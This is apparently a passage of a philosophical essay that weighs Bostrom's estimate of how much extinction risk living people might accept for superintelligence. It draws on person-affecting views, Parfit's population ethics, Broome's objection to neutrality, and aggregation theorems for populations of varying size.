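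Some readers objected that Bostrom's argument suits a sick person of 80 much better than a healthy person of 20. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He adds that many theories of social welfare give extra weight to the worst off, which would make the best launch date earlier. Living people would disagree about the date even if no more children were ever going to be born.

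A related objection is that ordinary medicine might slow ageing, so the young could live much longer without superintelligence and would lose less by waiting. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that within five years cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they would face today by waiting ten. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is, even though it could change the answer more than many of the factors he models in detail. In the online discussion, Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, and that civilisation might collapse while people waited for it.

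The young also have more to lose if a life of about seventy years is enough. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", people over seventy gain little from living longer, while an early launch might prevent the young from living that long. He rejects it, arguing that extra years now seem less valuable only because old age brings illness and loneliness. People want the extra years even with those problems. Tsevat and colleagues (1998), whom he cites, asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

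MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, agrees that most of us want to go on living for a very long time, but he sees no reason to think that a society of longer-lived people is better, and so no case for spending public money on extending the normal lifespan. If he is right, a 1,400-year life expectancy should do little to raise the limit on how much extinction risk society accepts. But preference aggregation can't separate what people want from what makes a society better, because any extra years people want count towards their utilities and therefore towards the sum.

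Both models also assume that everyone shares in the benefits. If only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest stay at 40, the average after a successful launch is 176 years, and the limit is 1 − 40/176, or 77%. But nine people in ten would gain nothing, so they would refuse any risk if they cared only about their own lifespan. Neither model includes the possibility that AI could leave people in conditions worse than death, which would lower the limit further. Both objections apply even if only living people count.

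### The certain death of 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk in his model can also be read more broadly, as the share of the population that we should expect to die when superintelligence is launched. On that reading, as in Jones's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Killing about 8 billion people so that the other 250 million could live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, and a critic of the paper argued that the gamble is no better.

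Bostrom replied that he had meant the model to show only that launching increases life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and that calling a 97% risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The simple model ignores the distribution of benefits and the falling value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress to continue is not, even if the two have equally good outcomes. Egalitarians may also object to a lottery that gives everyone the same chance but leaves some with centuries of life and others with nothing.

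These reasons for thinking the killing worse than the gamble concern only the interests and rights of the living. But they don't show that the gamble is acceptable, and it is clearly worse in one respect, because the 250 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas after extinction no one could. Someone who gives even a little weight to later generations has a reason to prefer the outcome with survivors, and a calculation about living people's own lives leaves that reason out. The critic's argument therefore combines a moral objection to mass killing, which has nothing to do with future people, with a comparison that depends on them. The comparison also applies to the later models. They count a 32% risk at launch the same as the certain death of 32% of living people, so their calculations also leave out whether anyone survives to have children.

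### What people want besides a long life

Many people would rather humanity continued after their own deaths, and most parents would accept a shorter life for their children's sake. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that most of Bostrom's analysis replaces people's preferences with a measure of their well-being. He suspects that an average person, asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he rejects a form of paternalism that exposes everyone to a 95% risk of death.

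How much this objection involves future people depends on what the preferences are about. Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have longer to live anyway, while grandchildren may want an earlier one so that their grandparents live to see it. That is plausible when both are alive. But grandchildren who haven't been born yet can't want an earlier launch for anyone's sake, so nothing offsets their grandparents' concern for them.

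Bostrom acknowledges in another footnote that people may also have preferences about possible future generations. When asked online about people who simply don't want the world to end, he said this would need a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had put off.

Even a modest preference of this kind makes a large difference. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, living people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely could wait about 22 years instead of 8.8. This would halve the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. The sacrifice is small because moving the launch a few years either way from the best date hardly changes how long people can expect to live.

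Haggstrom also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that launching superintelligence should at least require the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison makes the omission easy to miss because patients normally decide for themselves whether to take the risk, whereas a few people could decide for 8 billion whether to launch superintelligence. When a reader objected that the analysis seemed to put a social planner in the patient's place, Bostrom answered that one can work out the trade-offs to inform a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means that the resulting limit, whether 5% or 97%, gives nobody permission to impose such a risk on others.

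A vote would still include only the living. Several of Bostrom's critics thought his calculation was wrong to leave out everyone else, and one asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way. A generation with an average of 30 years left, offered a 2% chance of living for 1,600 years and a 98% chance of extinction, would expect 32 years from the gamble and by that reasoning should have taken it. Its calculation would have left us out as merely possible people, and if several generations had received such an offer, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago.

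## Whether leaving out possible people is a mistake

If an earlier generation had risked extinction and died out, we would never have existed, but it isn't obvious that this would have been bad for us. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction would be terrible for the people it kills, but the births it prevents would not be a further loss. If this view is right, a calculation that covers only living people may leave out nothing that matters.

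### Three versions of the view

In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, the philosopher Derek Parfit contrasts impersonal principles, such as that we ought to increase happiness, with person-affecting ones, such as that it is better to do what affects people for the better. Adding a happy person to the world increases happiness, but it need not affect anyone for the better.

In an essay he left unfinished when he died, Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, separates a claim about outcomes from a claim about acts. The claim about outcomes is that one of them cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. The claim about acts is that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Both leave open whose losses count, and there are three main answers:

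1. Only living people count.
2. People who will be born whatever we do count as well.
3. Everyone who comes to exist counts, but bringing people into existence does not benefit them.

An online cost estimate, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, gives the example of planting a bomb set to go off in a thousand years. If only living people count, planting the bomb harms nobody. If people who will be born regardless of what we do also count, it harms everyone alive when it goes off, but the births it prevents after that still don't matter.

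Counting everyone who comes to exist makes a difference when there are more than two options. Suppose a government can launch an AI system that would soon kill everyone, or it can refrain and store nuclear waste either well or badly. Because one option is extinction, no future person is certain to exist. Someone who counts only people who are certain to exist must therefore ignore victims of a leak who are born later, even when comparing the two ways of storing waste. Someone who counts everyone who comes to exist can object to the bad storage on those victims' behalf, but still can't object to extinction on behalf of people who are never born.

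All three versions treat extinction alike if it would come soon, because the only people who would exist whether or not it happens are already alive. None of the versions makes it a minor matter. The cost estimate puts the loss to the 7.6 billion people then alive at an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life. It assumes that spending $1 billion a year would cut the risk of extinction over a century from 1% to 0.99%. Each year of life saved would then cost about $9,200, which is more than the best global health programmes spend to save one but compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries. Bostrom's 97% limit was so high because he weighed the same deaths against the very long lives that AI might bring.

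### The case for leaving possible people out

In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer asks whether adding happy people to the world is good, apart from any effect on people who already exist. He quotes the best-known denial, from the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

Narveson (1967) had argued for this several years earlier in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*. Critics of utilitarianism had objected that it would oblige us to have as many happy children as possible. Narveson replies that for a utilitarian, every duty arises on account of someone whose happiness our action would change. If a couple have a happy child, the parents' happiness may have increased, but the child's has not, because there was no earlier or alternative state in which the child was less happy.

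He illustrates the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that something will soon make the Fervians much happier. The king means that Fervia is about to annex a city of extremely happy Martians. Average happiness in Fervia will rise, but none of the original citizens will be any happier, and they would rightly feel cheated. Someone who counts a new child's happiness as an increase in the general happiness has changed the group in the same way.

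The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings, and did not know how to argue with anyone who felt differently. Narveson thinks there is nothing to argue about, because population size is a matter of taste unless it affects how well people's lives go. He thinks we have duties to whatever people there are, but no duty to create people so that we can have duties to them, just as we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make more of them so that we can keep them. He accepts the implication that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without.

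Another argument is that failing to create someone leaves no victim. If an act can be wrong only when it wrongs someone, then failing to create people can't be wrong on their account, since nobody can owe anything to people who are never born. Parfit rejects the principle that a wrong act must wrong someone, but grants that it has psychological and moral force.

The hardest argument to answer is that being born can't have benefited us. A benefit makes someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and if we had never existed, there would have been no "us" to be worse off. Parfit replies that most benefits are good in themselves and not only by comparison. Friendship, for example, is good for us because of what it is like, even though it is also better than having no friends. Similarly, he argues that killing people harms them when the rest of their lives would have been good, although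 being dead is not a way of being badly off. Following the philosopher Jeff McMahan, he concludes that a life worth living gives the person living it an "existential benefit", even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

Someone can agree that a life is good for the person living it and still deny that we have any reason to create that person. If we create happy people, they will have reason to be grateful, but if we don't, nobody will have reason to complain. The disagreement is therefore about whether we have a moral reason to do things that people would be grateful for, or only to avoid things they could complain about. Parfit thinks avoiding complaints may matter more, but that this is a difference of degree.

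### When our choices determine who is born

Three of Parfit's cases test the idea that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for someone. Ruth is pregnant, and her child will die of a disease at forty instead of living to eighty unless she takes a painless treatment. Sarah can have a child, but any child of hers would have the same disease and die at forty, after a life well worth living. Clare would have a child with the disease if she conceived now, but if she waited two months she would have a different child, who would live to eighty.

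Ruth ought to take the treatment for her child's sake, and most people think Sarah may have her child. Most also think Clare should wait, but the non-identity problem makes it hard to explain why. If Clare conceives now, this is not worse for the child she has, who would otherwise never have existed. Saying that it is worse for "her child" hides the difficulty, because those words would refer to different people depending on what she does. We also can't say that she wrongs the child by giving it a short life, since Sarah gives her child the same life and does nothing wrong.

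It also arises on a much larger scale. If a cheap energy policy worsened global warming, most of the people it killed centuries from now would never have existed under a cleaner policy. Most of the people killed by the bomb with the thousand-year timer would likewise never have existed if it hadn't been planted, because planting it would slightly alter the lives of people nearby, and the effects would spread and change who was born. Taken strictly, then, even the versions of the view that count some future people leave out almost everyone born more than a few generations from now.

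One person-affecting reply is to accept this. The philosopher David Boonin, whose book Parfit discusses, agrees that Clare's choice makes the outcome worse but denies that she acts wrongly. Most of us think it would be better, though not obligatory, to give a small sum to save a distant child's life, and Boonin thinks Clare's case is similar. He finds it harder to defend an energy policy that makes us slightly richer and kills tens of thousands of people in five hundred years, but believes that every other solution is even less plausible. Parfit answers that we excuse people from giving to charity because giving requires a sacrifice, and that if Clare could wait without anyone making a sacrifice or having their rights violated, it would be wrong for her to make things go much worse.

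A more moderate reply is that we have some reason to care about such effects, but less than if they were worse for particular people. Parfit calls this the Two-Tier View. For anyone who still ranks outcomes by what is worse for particular people, he offers the following case:

| Outcome | Mary | Kate | Ruth | Jill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | lives to 70 | lives to 50 | never exists | never exists |
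| E | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 25 | never exists |
| F | never exists | never exists | lives to 30 | lives to 10 |

Only Kate exists in both D and E, and she does better in E. Only Ruth exists in both E and F, and she does better in F. If we count only people who exist in both outcomes, each step from D to F is an improvement, yet the two people in D have 120 years of life in total and the two in F have 40.

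The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested that how good an outcome is may depend on which alternatives are available. Parfit thinks this can't be true, because saving ten lives is better than saving five whether or not anyone can do either. But whether an act is wrong can depend on the alternatives. If we can save a stranger only by risking our own life, we may refuse. But if we take the risk and could save two strangers at no extra danger, it would be wrong to save only one. The person-affecting view is therefore easier to defend as a view about what we owe people than as a ranking of outcomes. This is awkward for preference aggregation, which needs a ranking.

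But in the cases of Clare and the energy policy, we can suppose that the same number of people live either way. Someone could agree that if a child is going to be born, it should be the one with the better life, and still deny that it is better for an extra child to be born. The non-identity problem therefore shows that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, but it doesn't show that extinction is worse because fewer people will live.

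### A last generation that lives for a thousand years

Parfit also describes a case of extinction in which people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, this outcome is no worse than humanity's survival, and nobody has acted wrongly.

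Parfit thinks both conclusions are deeply mistaken. If existential benefits count, he can say that humanity's survival would be much better for its many future members than the long lives would be for the people who have them. For example, 8 billion people living for a thousand years would live 8 trillion years in total. If the population stayed at 8 billion and people continued to live for about 80 years, another million years of human history would include about 100 trillion people, who would live a thousand times as many years in total.

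Parfit doesn't think the total settles the matter, however. He would prefer a million people with superb lives to a hundred billion whose lives were barely worth living, even if the larger population had a hundred times as much well-being in total. He thinks an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more altogether, and in another if it benefits each person more. The thousand-year lives are better in the second way, since each person gets over twelve times as many years. His verdict therefore depends on our successors having good lives, which he thinks likely because they could prevent most human suffering.

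Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that this future has no victims. Everyone gets the life they chose, and on Narveson's view nobody has a duty to keep the human race going. We already think that people may decide not to have children, and here everybody happens to make the same decision, which makes the reply easier to accept. People who hold a person-affecting view don't have to tolerate AI risk either. They can condemn an AI system that killed everyone as strongly as anyone else can, because it would cut billions of lives short without consent.

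A less stark position is that the childless outcome is worse but people are still permitted to choose it. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to give some benefits to people alive now instead of greater benefits to future people, just as we ought to save our own child before several strangers. But he denies that this would make the outcome better, and he warns that if each generation did the same, together they might wreck the Earth.

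### Miserable lives and happy lives

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who will do nothing but suffer, yet few think it is wrong not to create a happy one. Frick (2014) defends this asymmetry in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*. In his version, we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that we can foresee would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because we can foresee that it would be worth living.

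The asymmetry is a problem for the person-affecting view because never existing isn't better for the miserable child, just as it isn't worse for the happy one. Counting only people who will exist whatever we do makes the problem worse, because it leaves out the miserable child. We might also count people we have decided to create, but *The Morality of Causing People to Exist* points out that this goes in a circle. While the child is merely possible, its interests don't count, so we may decide to create it. Once we have decided, its interests do count, so we ought to change our minds, but if we do, its interests stop counting again.

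Narveson has a neater solution. If we have a duty to relieve suffering wherever it exists, a couple who knowingly have a miserable child break it, because the child suffers and they could have prevented it. A couple who don't have a happy child break no duty, even if parents ought to make their children as happy as possible, because there is no child they are failing to make happy. Someone can break a duty of this kind only if the person affected exists, but can comply with it even if no such person exists.

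Parfit objects that this treats harms and benefits differently without good reason. If fifty years of suffering can be bad for someone who would otherwise never have existed, then fifty years of happiness can be good for such a person. Defenders of the person-affecting view reply that the harm and the benefit may be equally real but create different duties. Frick tries to support this reply by arguing that our reasons to benefit people concern the people themselves, not the total amount of well-being. *Against Conditional Beneficence* responds that even a utilitarian can care about each person for their own sake, and that caring about people in this way is not by itself a reason to ignore the good of creating them.

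Counting possible people according to the asymmetry can also have the unwelcome effect of raising the acceptable risk of extinction instead of lowering it. Suppose that humanity's survival would bring a million more people into existence, 1% of whom would have miserable lives. Those 10,000 lives would count against survival, but the other 990,000 would not count in its favour. One reader of *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* concluded that someone fully committed to the asymmetry should probably want extinction to be more likely.

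The smallest concession that avoids this is to let happy lives outweigh miserable ones but add nothing beyond that. Another reply could follow Narveson's examples more closely. His couples know that their own child would suffer, because of a hereditary disease or extreme poverty, whereas a society that avoids extinction doesn't know this about any particular descendant. But it can be almost certain that some of its descendants will suffer, so this reply works only if the duty falls on parents and not on society as a whole.

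### Broome's objection to neutrality

If adding happy people is neutral, we can ignore a policy's effect on the size of the population, as we usually do. When governments estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people saved but not their descendants, who will outnumber them after a few generations. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, finds this attitude very attractive but argues that it can't be part of a coherent account of which outcomes are better.

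Broome first shows that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". Suppose that adding someone who will live for 40 years is as good as not adding them, and that the same is true if they will live for 60. Then the two additions must be equally good. But if the same person could have either life, the longer one is better. So at most one level of well-being can be neutral in this sense, whereas the attitude he is examining applies to a wide range of ordinary lives.

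We could say instead that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not equally good either. Some choices do seem to be like this. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French forces, and perhaps neither option was better although they were not equal. Broome's objection is that neutrality of this kind is "greedy", because it can cancel out real goods and harms. Take three outcomes:

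- In A, a man lives to 80, and a certain woman never exists.
- In B, the man lives to 80, and the woman exists and lives to 40.
- In C, the man lives to 60, and the woman lives to 70.

B is not worse than A, because adding the woman is neutral. C is better than B, because the total is higher and the shorter of the two lives is much longer than in B. So C can't be worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the man loses twenty years and the woman exists, so her existence, which was supposed to be neutral, has cancelled out his loss.

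The effect grows with the number of people added or removed. Broome expects global warming to kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change the size of the population for centuries, and this change may be large enough to cancel out the badness of the deaths. We would then have to say global warming is not bad, which he finds absurd.

Extinction changes the population far more than global warming would. If neutrality is greedy, the absence of all later generations could cancel out the deaths of everyone alive, so that extinction would be neither better nor worse than survival. It could also cancel out any benefits AI brings to the living. There might then be no level of risk at which going ahead became worse than holding back, so greedy neutrality would not support a 97% limit or a 5% limit. Living people's interests alone can set a limit only if possible people count for nothing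 at all, which is not the case under greedy neutrality.

One reply is that we should expect greediness when two things are hard to compare. Suppose that becoming a musician would be neither better nor worse for someone than becoming a lawyer. If the musician's job paid slightly less, that would be a real loss, but becoming a musician would probably still not be worse. This comparison makes Broome's example less strange. But anyone who gives this reply has to accept that we can't ignore the size of the population, and calling the addition of people neutral was meant to let us ignore it.

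Broome suggests a better reply, which is to give up neutrality about outcomes but keep it about duties. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one. Broome raises, only as a possibility, the idea that societies likewise have no responsibility for the size of the population and may ignore even a very large effect on it. If he is right, a government may be entitled to leave possible people out of its decision, but it can't justify doing so by saying that their absence makes the outcome no worse. The alternative is to choose a single neutral level, or critical level, and count every added life above it as an improvement.

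### Reasons to regret extinction that don't depend on benefits to possible people

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them painfully and too soon. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that extinction seems different because nobody outlives those who die. The loss of later generations' happiness is only one explanation of why that matters.

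Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife*, asks us to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He also borrows a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and is slowly dying out. Neither scenario shortens our lives, yet Scheffler expects that most of us would lose confidence in much of what we do, because in research, politics, art and bringing up children we take it for granted that others will come after us. By contrast, we are fairly calm about the fact that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that, in at least one sense, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

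He thinks this reaction would be reasonable and not just a fact about our psychology. Suppose people had lost interest in life because humanity was about to end, and a powerful being could either restore humanity's future or give everyone a drug that made them falsely believe in it. Either would restore their motivation, but few of us would think the drug just as good, because we want our projects to actually have successors.

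The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, doubts that this shows what Scheffler wants it to show. Our lives would have no value without oxygen or the Big Bang, but it doesn't follow that we care about these more than about our families. The comparison is also unfair, since we imagine the end of humanity vividly and the deaths of everyone we love only in the abstract. And our projects may require only that humanity continue for a few generations after us, in which case an extinction five hundred years from now would not undermine them. Trisel (2004) goes further in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* and disputes the claim that our efforts are pointless if humanity will one day cease to exist.

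Even with these limits, Scheffler's argument complicates Parfit's thousand-year case. The people in that case are like those in James's infertile world, except that they live much longer. If Scheffler is right, many of them would find their lives emptier than they expected. They would then have reason to regret their choice for their own sakes, and any version of the person-affecting view can accept that reason.

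Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, proposes a reason to want humanity to survive that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and contrasts this with the idea that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Fanciullo explains the comparison with great works of art and wonders of nature by saying that valuing such things properly partly involves wanting them to survive. Someone can therefore be neutral about adding one more happy person and still think it would be terrible if there were no more people at all.

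Frick's reason for avoiding extinction fits common opinion well. It explains why the death of 97% of humanity seems better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, since humanity would survive the first. But it isn't a person-affecting reason in the strict sense, because it would make extinction worse even if extinction were worse for no one. It also depends on what counts as humanity. *'Humanity'*, a paper that discusses Frick's argument, observes that people seldom use the word to mean simply all living humans, and that humanity seems closer to a corporate body distinct from its members. If so, a small population might preserve humanity's value as well as a large one, and Frick's reason would favour avoiding extinction but not a larger population.

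Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, is sceptical of any such value. He argues that it doesn't matter, from an impersonal point of view, when humanity disappears. He thinks the wish for survival is reasonable for local and personal reasons, because people want successors who will remember them and carry on what they care about. That wish can be an important part of a good life, but other considerations can override it, for instance if the successors would suffer badly. Since humanity must end eventually, an advantage of Lenman's view is that it doesn't treat extinction as a tragedy whenever it happens. But Frick could reply that we have reason not to burn a painting now, even though it will decay one day.

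Elizabeth Finneron-Burns derives a similar limit from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or early death, and traumatise the people who lived through it. She accepts only the last two, because only they give a person grounds to reject a principle. On this view, a painless extinction that everyone freely accepted would wrong nobody.

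*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) argues that a unanimous decision to end humanity would have victims among past people, even if it had none among future people. Earlier generations gave up their lives and livelihoods for the sake of posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

### Which of these reasons living people's preferences could register

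The sum of living people's utilities includes the harms that Finneron-Burns admits, since pain, early death and trauma all lower those utilities. It also includes the wish for successors that Lenman defends, to the extent that people have it.

Scheffler's scenarios involve people who live on for years knowing that humanity is about to end. If AI killed everyone suddenly, nobody would have time to lose heart, so a measure of how living people's lives actually go would miss most of what he describes. Their preferences could still reflect it, because people can prefer that their work outlast them even if they would never know that it hadn't. The risk could also demoralise them in advance. People who spend ten years waiting for a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone may start to abandon long projects well before the launch, and that loss remains even if the launch succeeds.

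The sum includes only the utilities of living people, so the value of humanity and our debts to the past can affect it only through living people who care about them. Someone with a utility of 1 without AI, 2 if it succeeds and 0 for their own death would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for themselves. If they believe that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and this lowers the utility they give to extinction from 0 to −1, their limit falls to 33%. The limit would fall just as far if they merely wanted someone to remember them and this lowered the utility by the same amount.

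Frick's argument might persuade that person, but if he is right, humanity has the same value whether or not they are persuaded. If a generation stopped caring about humanity's survival, its limit would return to 50%, even though on Frick's view extinction would be just as bad as before. Similarly, living people can give weight to Parfit's existential benefits, but if they don't, the sum is the same whether their indifference is mistaken or justified.

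## Extending the aggregation theorem to people who may never exist

Harsanyi's theorem covers only a fixed group of people, so it doesn't give a society a rule for counting possible people. Economists and philosophers have since proved versions that let the number of people vary, using well-being instead of preferences. Each possible person's contribution to the sum depends on how well their life would go if they existed. These theorems therefore rank outcomes by well-being and do not supply preferences for people who may never exist.

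### A critical level for new lives

In *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003) describe each option by what would happen in different states of the world, each with a known probability. They measure well-being over a whole life and assign 0 to a neutral life, which is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. Unlike P-efficiency, their theorem assigns no number to never being born, because they think such a number would have no reasonable interpretation.

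Without such a number, the Pareto principle can't cover people who exist in only some states, so Blackorby and colleagues apply it only to options under which the same people exist in every state. For these options, they assume that a prospect's value to a person is that person's expected well-being, that society also follows expected utility theory, and that it makes no difference who has which life (anonymity). It follows, much as in Harsanyi's theorem, that society should maximise expected total well-being when comparing options with the same number of people.

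Options that carry a risk of extinction almost never meet this condition. To rank them, Blackorby and colleagues assume a fixed critical level of well-being, where adding a person at exactly that level to any state never changes how an option ranks. Suppose one person has a well-being of 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, while another has 12 in the first state and never exists in the second. If the critical level is 4, we can add the second person to the second state with a well-being of 4, and the option is as good as before. Both people now exist in both states, so we can add up their expected well-being.

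Filling in every blank like this gives a general formula. If c is the critical level, pⱼ is the probability of state j, and uᵢⱼ is person i's well-being in that state, then

**value of an option = Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ (uᵢⱼ − c)**

where the second sum covers only the people who exist in state j. Take ten future people, each with a well-being of 5. With a critical level of 0, as on the total view, they add 50 to the value of the outcome. With a critical level of 5 they add nothing. With a critical level of 6 they subtract 10, although all of them have lives worth living.

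The critical level also changes the acceptable risk. Suppose ten living people would each have a well-being of 10 without AI, 20 if AI succeeds and 0 if it kills everyone. If we count only them, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 100/200, or 50%. If we also count the ten future people, who will live at 5 with or without AI unless humanity dies out, a critical level of 0 lowers the limit to 1 − 150/250, or 40%. With a level of 5, it stays at 50%. With a level of 6, it rises to 1 − 90/190, or about 53%, because lives at 5 then make the outcome worse and extinction would prevent them. We don't need to subtract the critical level for the living because they exist in every outcome, so it cancels out.

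Blackorby and colleagues give their own example of extinction, in which astronomers in 2100 discover an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. If nobody acts, 10 billion people live, with an average well-being of 50. A very expensive programme has a one-in-two chance of diverting the asteroid. If it succeeds, 20 billion people live, with an average of 40, and if it fails, 10 billion live, with an average of 35. With a critical level of 0, acting has a value of 575 billion and doing nothing has a value of 500 billion. With a critical level of 20, the values are 275 billion and 300 billion. Acting is better only if the critical level is below 15.

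They also consider letting the critical level vary. Their other axioms allow it to depend on the number of people but not on their well-being. For example, a society could use a level of 0 for the first 10 billion people and 6 for everyone after that. This comes close to the view that humanity's survival matters but its size does not.

### Non-existence as part of a prospect

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, formally treat non-existence, written Ω, as one more condition a person could be in. A child who will be born only if humanity survives a 30% risk of extinction then has a prospect like anyone else's, with a 70% chance of a particular life and a 30% chance of Ω.

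They begin with a single ranking of prospects that applies to everyone, so it already includes comparisons between people. Three axioms connect it to society's ranking. First, society's ranking depends only on which prospect each person faces. Second, if each option gives everyone in a group the same prospect, society ranks the options in the same order that the individual ranking gives those prospects. Third, exchanging people's positions in one part of a lottery doesn't change how society ranks the lottery.

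It follows that society should judge an option as if it were choosing one possible person at random and considering that person's prospect. Suppose Ann will certainly live at welfare level 8, while Bob has a 50% chance of living at level 4 and otherwise won't exist. A randomly chosen person has a 50% chance of 8, a 25% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of nonexistence (Ω). If we add a third person who never exists under any option, the chances become 33%, 17% and 50%. We could add any number of such people, so adding them must not affect the ranking of options. The theorem therefore requires Omega Independence, under which mixing the same chance of Ω into two prospects never changes which is better.

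McCarthy and colleagues do not assume that we can compare every pair of prospects, and they drop the continuity and independence axioms of expected utility theory. They allow only finitely many people in each lottery, though *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) had already extended Harsanyi's original theorem to infinite populations.

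The theorem's implications for possible people depend on how the individual ranking compares Ω with actual lives. This comparison is an input to the theorem, and several quite different comparisons satisfy its axioms.

| How non-existence compares with living | Effect of adding ten people at 5 |
|---|---|
| As good as a life at 0 | Better by 50 |
| As good as a life at 6 | Worse by 10 |
| Not compared; a prospect is worth what it offers if the person exists | Better if average well-being is below 5, worse if it is above |
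| Incomparable with every life | No ranking |
| Incomparable with lives between −10 and 10 | No ranking |

Many utilitarians think that a world containing one person in agony is worse than an empty world, but existing isn't worse for that person than not existing. If the individual ranking represented only what is better for people, these utilitarians would have to reject the axiom about groups who face the same prospect. McCarthy and colleagues take no position on whether existence can be better or worse for someone. When a prospect includes Ω, they allow its place in the individual ranking to represent how good it would be if one person faced that prospect and no one else might exist.

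### Ann, Bob and people certain to exist

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, try to avoid the question altogether. In an earlier version of the paper, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, they point out that Omega Independence still involves comparing risky existence with non-existence. Their own main axiom compares prospects only for people who are certain to exist. They introduce it with two options, each with two equally likely states, which we can think of as the results of a coin toss:

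| | Option f: Ann | Option f: Bob | Option g: Ann | Option g: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Tails | never exists | 7 | never exists | 1 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann, who exists only if the coin lands heads and has a well-being of 1 if she does. Bob exists either way. Option f gives him an equal chance of 1 or 7, and option g gives him an equal chance of 1 or 9, so his prospects are better under g, and the axiom implies that g is the better option. Someone maximising expected average well-being would have to choose f, because its average is 1 on heads and 7 on tails, while g's average is 5 on heads and 1 on tails.

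The axiom applies only when three conditions hold. The same people must exist in each state under both options. Anyone who might not exist must be unaffected by the choice and have the same well-being whenever they do exist. And it must be possible to rearrange the states, in the same way for everyone certain to exist, so that each of them does at least as well under one option as under the other. Because of the last condition, the axiom alone doesn't require society to be indifferent between an equal and an unequal lottery that give each person the same chances, so an egalitarian can accept it. But the full set of axioms implies this indifference.

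To see how adding up well-being follows, suppose Bob and Cat are both certain to exist. Imagine that when they are alone, it is better for them to have 5 and 2 than 3 each, but that when Ann also exists, it is better for them to have 3 each. Now compare two lotteries in which Ann exists only on heads:

- In the first, Bob and Cat have 3 each on heads, and 5 and 2 on tails.
- In the second, they have 5 and 2 on heads, and 3 each on tails.

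By assumption, the first lottery has the better outcome whichever way the coin lands, so society should prefer it. But Bob has an equal chance of 5 or 3 in both lotteries, Cat has an equal chance of 2 or 3, and Ann's prospects are the same, so the main axiom implies that the lotteries are equally good. These conclusions contradict each other, so society's ranking of how well Bob and Cat do can't depend on whether Ann exists. Together with anonymity and continuity, this independence implies that the value of an outcome is the sum of a separate contribution from each person.

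Gustafsson and colleagues also assume that there is some level of well-being at which, if everyone has it, adding one more person at that level makes no difference. Because each person's contribution is separate, the same level works for every population. This lets them extend the sum to lotteries. Suppose the critical level is 3, Ann exists only on heads with a well-being of 8, and Dan exists only on tails with a well-being of 9. Adding Dan to heads at 3 makes no difference. He is now certain to exist, so we can swap his well-being on heads and tails without changing his prospects, giving him 9 on heads and 3 on tails. All the value is now on heads, where we can add it up. We can do the same with any lottery, so society should maximise the expected sum.

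The resulting formula is the one Blackorby and colleagues found, except that it can also give extra weight to people who are badly off. Gustafsson and colleagues call the whole family total utilitarianism for convenience, but the strict total view weights everyone's well-being equally and uses a critical level of 0.

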